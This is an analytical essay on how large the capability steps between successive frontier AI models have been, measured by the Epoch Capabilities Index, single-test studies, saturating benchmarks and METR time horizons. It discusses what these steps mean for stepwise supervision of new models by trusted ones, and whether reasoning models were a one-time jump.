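Some record holders are hardly new models. GPT-5.5 Pro is a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI released both on the same day, and the Pro version scores 3.0 points higher. The Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 lead their standard versions by 2.1 and 1.8 points. So extra computation per answer raised the score about as much as a typical change of record holder did.

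According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, models have held the record for a median of about seven weeks since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. GPT-4 held it for a year, and o1 had the next longest stay, at just over three months. In eight of the 17 changes of leader, one OpenAI model overtook another.

The Decoder concludes that the steps now come faster but are smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. That is true of this comparison, but the steps have not shrunk steadily. The four between GPT-4 and o1-mini were each 1.2 points or less, smaller than most of the steps since o1. Two large steps followed, then a steady run of moderate ones. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, roughly the pace of a two-point step every seven weeks.

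### Releases and generations

The steps look very different if we compare whole generations. The next table compares models whose major version numbers differ by one.

| From | To | Months apart | Step in ECI points | Edition of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 12 | 7.2 | December 2025 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 29 | 23.8 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 13 to 14 | 16 | later |
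| Claude 3 Opus | Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 16.5 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 18.6 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 14 | 18.7 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 17.4 | September 2026 |

All of these steps except the first are between 16 and 24 points, roughly eight to twelve times the median step between record holders. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a rise from 18% to 59% on a benchmark like WeirdML, and from 2% to 72% on one like ARC-AGI. But new models broke the record ten times along the way, by an average of 2.4 points.

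The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is the hardest to measure. The September edition leaves out models from before 2023, so the figure of 7.2 comes from the December edition, where the two models' 90% intervals overlap by more than 7 points. The September edition does include three later versions of GPT-3.5 (GPT-3.5 Turbo), and GPT-4 is 8 to 13 points above them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the June 2023 version scored 121.9. So this step may have been about 7 points or nearly twice that, and we can't tell from the index whether it was larger than the steps to o1-mini and o1.

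The size of GPT-6 Astra's step depends heavily on which earlier model it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as a new generation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points above the first model of the previous generation, 4 above the last one and 2 above its best competitor.

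The 2 points are an average across different subjects. Epoch AI also calculates indices for single subjects, scaled to match the general one (*Epoch Capabilities Index*). Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, 3 points below Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found that Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 90 Elo points in a test of long office projects, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 63%. In a test of business workflows, Astra scored 69% and Sol 60%. These are clear improvements, but nobody could tell from their size that Astra had been given a new major version number.

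The table doesn't include the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). When Epoch AI's staff gave the two models real tasks from their own work, neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

In stepwise supervision, the relevant step is from the best model that people already trust to the model being supervised. If a company comes to trust each release in time for it to help supervise the next, the step is the gap between successive releases. If establishing trust takes a year, the supervisor will be about a generation behind.

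### Anthropic's and Google's own models

A company has full access only to its own models, so its own sequence of models may matter more for supervision than the overall record. The table below lists each model that set a new best for Anthropic or Google, starting in the first half of 2024.

| Company | Model | Release | ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.5 | – |
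| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 3.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | Oct 2024 | 134.3 | 4.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 1.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 144.4 | 1.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 146.9 | 2.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 150.0 | 3.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 5.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 155.9 | 1.0 |
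| | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.8 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | – |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (new version) | Sep 2024 | 132.7 | 5.5 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Dec 2024 | 135.2 | 2.5 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Jan 2025 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 8.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (new version) | Jun 2025 | 145.8 | 1.2 |
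| | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 7.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 154.6 | 1.6 |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 2026 | 157.1 | 2.5 |

The average step is 3.3 points for Anthropic and 3.7 for Google, compared with 2.1 for the overall record. Each company takes fewer, larger steps, and competitors raise the record between them. Google's score rose 7.2 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro had raised the overall record in between, so Gemini 3 Pro beat it by only 2.8.

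Google's sequence is more uneven than Anthropic's. Three of its eight steps account for about 70% of its progress, and its 8.4-point step to Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger than any in the table of overall records. Anthropic's largest step, 7.5 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.9 points lower than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier, and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 points lower than the March version. Differences this small could be noise.

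### The same test for every generation

The ECI compares models that mostly took different tests. Two studies published in 2026, in very different areas, each used a single test to compare several generations of models.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) collected 615 open-ended questions from 238 business-school cases for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker at its stock-market launch. Another asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who works badly with others. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, averaging about 14 items, and had an AI model mark which items an answer satisfied. To check the AI's marking, three trained people graded a subset without seeing its scores. The researchers ran four OpenAI models on the full set of questions.

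| Model | Average share of checklist satisfied | Step in percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 16.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 4.2 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 2.3 | 0.19 |

The improvement was broad. Over the four models, scores rose by 29 percentage points on numerical questions and 21 on the others, and by more than 10 in all 12 disciplines with at least 15 questions. But most of the gain came in the first step. On the ECI, GPT-5 is 12.5 points above GPT-4.1, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. On the business questions, by contrast, GPT-5's improvement was only a quarter as large as GPT-4.1's in percentage points, and about a third as large in log-odds.

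Patel and colleagues attribute the small last step to the approaching ceiling. The last step was also small, at 1.1 points, on a stricter score that counts only answers satisfying the entire checklist. That score rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4, but it may have less room left than this suggests, because a single unreasonable item is enough to fail an otherwise complete answer, and three leading models all failed the same 6% of items. Still, taking the best of those three models' answers to each question gives 92.8% on the lenient score, so a better model could probably have shown some further progress.

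The other possibility is that recent models have improved less at this kind of work than at mathematics and programming. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on the lenient measure and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, though Fable 5 is 10 points higher on the ECI. The researchers suggest that Anthropic concentrated on software engineering. It is hard to tell how much of the similarity in scores is due to smaller improvements in this kind of work and how much to the ceiling.

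Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, began with a standard human intelligence test. It was nearly useless for measuring steps because several models from 2024 had the maximum score on working memory, while almost all were below the first percentile of humans on visual reasoning. So the researchers built a harder test of 428 multiple-choice questions in nine parts. For example, models have to put up to 1,600 numbers in order, find what is missing from a picture, and work out which shapes would balance a set of scales. The balancing problems come in two versions, one in words and one drawn.

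The test was run on six Gemini models. The researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty and estimates how much higher a Gemini model's odds of a correct answer are than Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

| Model | Odds relative to 1.5 Flash | Scales in words | Scales in pictures | Missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | 46% | 31% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.7 | 62% | 28% | 55% |
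| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 87% | 69% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2 | 90% | 69% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 32.0 | 95% | 92% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.9 | 97% | 97% | 80% |

The steps within Google's Flash line (its smaller, faster models) and its Pro line (its larger ones) were about the same size in log-odds. From each model to the next in the same line, the odds rose by a factor of between 5.1 and 6.1. The paper describes the gains as progressively larger because it compares every model with the first one, so the ratios compound.

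The parts of that regular average changed very unevenly. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, the score on drawn scales rose from 28% to 69%, where guessing would earn 20%, but the score for finding missing parts didn't rise. Individual scores are uncertain because most parts have fewer than 50 questions. For instance, the 95% interval for the 28% score is 15% to 44%. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, and found similarly uneven progress in visual reasoning.

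Scores on this test are also near the maximum. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro both answered everything correctly in four of the nine parts, so those parts cannot show any difference between the two. Scores on the vocabulary part, which has 184 of the 428 questions, started at 96%. The researchers doubt that the test will detect progress in future generations of models.

### Steps hidden by a ceiling

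MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, was for years the most widely quoted benchmark for language models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 91.8% for o1. The steps from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and from GPT-4o to o1 look similarly small on MMLU, at 2.3 and 3.1 percentage points. On the ECI, the second step is much larger than the first, at 13.9 points compared with 2.6.

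Converting the MMLU scores to log-odds removes only a little of the difference from the ECI. In log-odds, the second step is 1.7 times as large as the first, while on the ECI it is five times as large. An exam like MMLU contains few questions that o1 could answer and GPT-4o could not, so its scores provide little information about the size of the step on any scale.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, later followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97% by July 2026. Kaliaperumal fits a trend to 14 results and finds that the odds of fixing a bug multiplied by about 5.8 each year, though some of the scores come from the companies and others from independent testers. By the end, the benchmark barely separated the leading models, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder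 test of the same kind, the order reversed and the gap was much larger, with Fable 5 at 80.0% and Sol at 64.6%.

Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but models eventually score too high on these for the tests to distinguish between them. MMLU could separate models for about four years, and SWE-bench Verified seems likely to do so for about two. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, has been useful for even less time. In July 2026 the record was 7.8%, held by GPT-5.6 Sol, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. OpenAI then reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, along with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skills. These scores leave almost no room for the next model to show improvement on any of the three tests.

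The ARC-AGI-3 scores are also poor guides to the size of the steps between these models. Opus 5 nearly quadrupled Sol's score, yet the two are only 0.5 points apart on the ECI. On Witness, a separate set of puzzles, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5, which suggests that some of its gain was specific to puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. Astra's result depended heavily on the software that connects a model to the puzzles. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark measured 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an alternative. Astra's step up from Opus 5's 30.2% is therefore either 33 or 70 percentage points, depending on the software.

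## How large have the steps been in the length of tasks models can finish?

Task length has no upper limit, so once models can finish nearly everything in a set of one-hour tasks, evaluators can look for tasks that take a day. METR's time horizons can therefore cover models from 2019 to the present. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3, a few minutes for GPT-4, and a little over two hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

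No single set of tasks covers that whole range. METR published its first suite, Time Horizon 1, in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Early in 2026 it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. To make that suite, METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised another 53. The November figures come from a third suite, Time Horizon 2, which has much longer tasks.

A model's horizon can differ a lot between suites. GPT-5's was 138 minutes on the first suite and 214 on the second, so the familiar figure of about two hours applies only to the first. To measure a step, we need both models' horizons from the same suite. The table below compares models within each of the first two suites and gives each step as a ratio and a number of doublings.

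| Step | Months apart | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 | 2 s to 9 s (×4.5, 2.2 doublings) | – |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 22 | 9 s to 36 s (×4.0, 2.0 doublings) | – |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 | 36 s to 5.4 min (×9.0, 3.2 doublings) | – |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 5.4 to 56 min (×10, 3.4 doublings) | 3.5 to 60 min (×17, 4.1 doublings) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 2 | 56 to 94 min (×1.7, 0.7 doublings) | 60 to 121 min (×2.0, 1.0 doublings) |
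| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 | 94 to 138 min (×1.5, 0.6 doublings) | 121 to 214 min (×1.8, 0.8 doublings) |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 | 138 to 289 min (×2.1, 1.1 doublings) | 214 to 320 min (×1.5, 0.6 doublings) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | – | 293 to 719 min (×2.5, 1.3 doublings) |

Opus 4.5 has two values under Time Horizon 1.1 because METR corrected its calculations in March 2026. The fourth row covers many releases, including the first reasoning models.

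Since February 2025, every step in the table has been between 0.6 and 1.3 doublings in task length. At METR's average slope, one doubling raises the chance of success on a borderline task only from 50% to about 65%.

Whole generations are much further apart. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the first suite and 5.9 times on the second. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was only 3.2 doublings, but it took 12 months, compared with 29 for GPT-4 to GPT-5. That was fast for its time, since the long-run trend is about 1.9 doublings a year. However, GPT-4's horizon on the first suite could have been as low as 2.5 minutes, which would make the step 2.1 doublings, close to the trend.

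Progress then nearly stopped. On Time Horizon 1.1, the original GPT-4, its November 2023 version and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) all have horizons of about 4 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only 5 or 6 minutes. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The ECI, which uses different tasks, also shows a long plateau followed by a fast climb.

Individual steps differ in size between the suites. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is nearly twice as large on the first suite as on the second, while the step from o3 to GPT-5 is smaller on the first. The total increase from o3 to Opus 4.5 differs much less, at 1.6 doublings on the first suite and 1.4 on the second. Overestimating one model's horizon makes the step before it too large and the step after it too small, and underestimating it does the reverse, so increases over longer stretches are more reliable than single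 steps.

METR also warns readers not to treat its reports as a complete record of the most capable models. Its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A step between two measured models may therefore span several releases and look larger than any step the developers had to supervise.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The largest recent step in the table shows how hard it is to tell a jump from noise. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.5 could do software tasks of about five hours half the time, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the expected step is a good deal smaller:

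$$\log_2\frac{719}{293} \approx 1.3 \text{ doublings measured}, \qquad \frac{2.5}{3.6} \approx 0.7 \text{ doublings expected}$$

At that pace, 1.3 doublings take 4.7 months, which would put Opus 4.6 a little over two months ahead of the trend.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Across that interval, the step from Opus 4.5 ranges from about a tenth of a doubling to almost four doublings. A model exactly on the trend would have had a horizon of about 8 hours, which is inside the interval. These step sizes treat the horizon of Opus 4.5 as exact, but METR's early 2026 interval for that model ran from about 2.8 to 12 hours.

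The interval is so wide because very few tasks were hard enough to inform the estimate. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the length of the rest. As a result, little evidence separates a jump from an ordinary step. At the average slope, raising the horizon from 8 hours to 12 raises the chance of success on an eight-hour task from 50% to about 59%, or about three more successes over 31 tasks.

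METR needed more long tasks, because running the same tasks again doesn't help much. Repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at UC Berkeley, found that all of a model's attempts at a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

In one respect, the interval overstates the uncertainty about the difference between the two models. It describes how far the estimate could move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, but a new set would probably shift both models in the same direction. Opus 4.6 is very likely the better model, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it is better by the usual amount or by several times that.

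The central estimate also changed. In February, METR put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. METR (2026) then reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The estimated step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 had been 1.4 doublings before the fix, and it changed without either model being retested.

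### The doubling time

METR first estimated that the length of tasks models can finish doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is three- to fourfold growth a year. The November 2026 estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Some of the increase is a real acceleration and some comes from the choice of tasks. METR's comparison of its first two task suites lets us partly separate the two.

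| Models included | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Reading down the first column, the tasks stay the same and the doubling time still falls from 196 days to 109. New tasks cannot explain that. Reading across a row, the period stays the same and the tasks change. For models from 2023 onward, the new suite cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131. So of the whole fall from 196 days to 131, slightly more than half came with the new suite. If we start in 2024 instead, the new suite accounts for only 20 of the 107 days. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.)

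The top row hardly changes because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old horizons.

Adding new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, which shortened the doubling time. The horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of its November 2023 version by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, a natural result of changing a suite without a strict rule for what belongs in it.

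METR also switched the software that runs the tests, which had a smaller effect. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks and rose from 116 to 119 minutes on the new ones.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days in the table but longer than the 89. Whether it shows a further acceleration depends on which earlier fit it is compared with. The estimate also uses another new task suite, so part of any change could again come from the tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives the same tenfold growth, which suggests that the pace held through 2026 rather than continuing to rise.

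Estimates of the doubling time over short periods vary a lot. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR's fit for the period since 2024, made a few months later on the same task suite, gave 109 days. So few models set records in a year that one strong release can change the estimate. Greenblatt had thought the best horizon could reach eight hours by that August, but it was a little over two. Greenblatt saw faster progress but no very large jumps.

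A shorter doubling time makes each step larger unless companies also release models more often. A model released three months after its predecessor adds less than half a doubling if horizons double every seven months, and about 0.8 of a doubling if they double every 3.6 months. Over a 14-month generation, horizons grow fourfold at the slower rate and about fifteenfold at the faster one.

### The November 2026 update

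Kinniment and colleagues added longer and harder tasks because the old suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On those whose answers can be checked automatically, the best public models reached horizons of 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model of March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

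Comparing the 27 hours with the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 probably understates the step. Over nine months, a doubling time of 3.6 months should have turned 12 hours into about 68. Going from 12 to 27 hours is only 1.2 doublings, which would mean that progress had slowed to less than half its usual pace just as METR was reporting fast growth. It is more likely that the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, that 12 hours was too high for Opus 4.6, or both.

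The update also covers work that no program can score. METR chose tasks that bear on whether AI can automate AI research, the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

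Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score but trail people on them. On checkable tasks, models have largely caught up with the people METR hired. This is roughly what we would expect from the way companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a computer can score millions of attempts at code or mathematics, but nobody can do that for the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and well-known skeptic of rapid AI transformation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

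Stepwise supervision also requires the trusted model to design tests and judge work that has no answer key. If models improve faster at producing checkable work than at judging work that can't be easily checked, the trusted model falls behind as a supervisor even while its time horizon doubles on schedule. Two tasks are thin evidence for this, and METR's staff are a demanding audience because they design evaluations professionally. A single round of results also doesn't show how quickly the models are catching up.

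### How much a doubling is worth

METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They still assumed that difficulty rises with human working time, but estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than the usual method on all 12 measures they tried, although the advantage came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

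The curve relating task length to difficulty for models rises in a nearly straight line for short and long tasks, but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes a few minutes. A model only slightly better than its predecessor can therefore move from a horizon of 4 minutes to one of 15. The tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more improvement.

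This has surprisingly little effect on how well METR's published figures measure the steps between models. Fithian and Nguyen also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line cuts across the flat stretch, so its time estimates are wrong for models of the GPT-4 era, but the order and spacing of the models still closely match their ability scores. A doubling in METR's published figures therefore represents a fairly constant gain in ability, but not always a doubling of the length of task a model can do.

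This may not hold for longer tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why the curve should stay straight beyond the task lengths that the old suite covered, and it could flatten again or become steep. If it is steep between 10 and 30 hours, that would help explain why the November horizons look low next to that of Opus 4.6.

Another weak point is that METR treats the human testers' times as exact. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time was stable but the horizons were much less so. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the models' intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because many of them would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

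METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, whose times would make long tasks look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. The true growth in horizons would then be faster than the published growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because only METR has the data.

Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well, but they give very different forecasts.

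### Reliability and real work

All the horizons so far are for tasks that a model gets right half the time, which is a low standard for a trusted assistant. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success but only 1 hour and 3 minutes for 80%. GPT-4's 80% horizon was 37 seconds. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubled about 6.7 times, compared with nearly eight times for the 50% horizon.

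The 80% figures are less reliable than they look, however. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its steepness. If a model begins to solve a few very long tasks, the curve becomes less steep, and the point where it crosses 80% can move toward shorter tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note that a model can therefore improve on hard tasks and receive a lower 80% horizon. Moss argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. METR has not tried to estimate horizons for 99% success, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

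METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference between METR's results and performance at real work is enormous. Naam compared estimates that extend METR's chart using ECI scores with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extended estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

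Those ratios concern the 80% horizon, which is the less reliable one, and they test extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. Naam's comparison over time is more informative about the size of steps. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, successive models are closer together in everyday research work than their horizons on METR's tasks suggest.

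## Were reasoning models a single jump or the start of a faster trend?

Reasoning models were both a single jump and the start of a faster trend. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by almost 13 points in late 2024, and the record has since risen more than twice as fast as before. By mid-2026, about a quarter of the gap between the record and the old trend came from the initial jump, and the rest came from the faster pace.

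### What changed in late 2024

Companies changed three things at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. They trained models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. The models learned to write out long reasoning before answering. Companies also began to use much more computing power for each answer.

OpenAI has not published its training method for o1. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described how it trained a similar model, R1, in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

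$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

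The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Training rewards it only for the final answer, so it learns whatever habits lead to more correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits require more text, and R1's answers grew much longer during training.

OpenAI reported large gains on three well-known tests. The GPT-4o and o1 scores come from its September 2024 announcement of o1, and the o3 scores come from that model's release in April 2025.

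| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 12% | 74% | 92% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 51% | 77% | 83% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 808 | 1,673 | 2,706 |

In log-odds, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was 3.0 in mathematics and 1.2 in science, and the step from o1 to o3 was 1.4 in mathematics and 0.4 in science. In programming, the second step was larger, at 1,033 rating points compared with 865 for the first, although o3 could run code during that test.

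The mathematics scores in the table are for one attempt per problem. When o1 wrote 64 answers and gave the most common one, its score rose from 74% to 83%. When a trained scoring model chose among 1,000 answers, the score reached 93%. Using more computing power to answer each problem therefore raised accuracy considerably without further training of o1 itself.

The gains were concentrated in certain subjects. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

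### Epoch AI's test for a lasting change

A jump and a faster trend look alike at first, because both put the next few models above the old line. By April 2026 there were enough models to try to separate them. Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from the results on individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks
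- a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and their own pace |
| Line with a bend | Straight, with at most one change of slope | The pace changes once |
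| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers tested the curves on data left out of the fit. They fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the scores over the following six months and recorded the typical error. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process. They also dropped observations to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on a single model.

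Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. A single straight line did clearly worse on all three. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the analysis shows that progress sped up but doesn't settle the exact shape of the curve.

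The reasoning split also had an advantage that the test could not remove, because Epoch AI drew the boundary between the two kinds of model when the rise in scores was already known. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to divide models this way.

WeirdML was the exception, in that a single line over the whole period predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. The researchers offer two explanations. One is that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on working under WeirdML's limits, which give a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. The other is that there was only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

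If the first explanation is right, the faster trend partly reflects which skills companies chose to train. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The business-school cases described earlier are consistent with that warning, since their largest gain came with GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model.

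Changes in the tests could also explain part of the acceleration, as Lewis suggests, but not all of it, because METR's doubling time fell even when the tasks stayed the same.

### Why the published rates differ

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the record ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, a 90% acceleration. In September 2026, it reported a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

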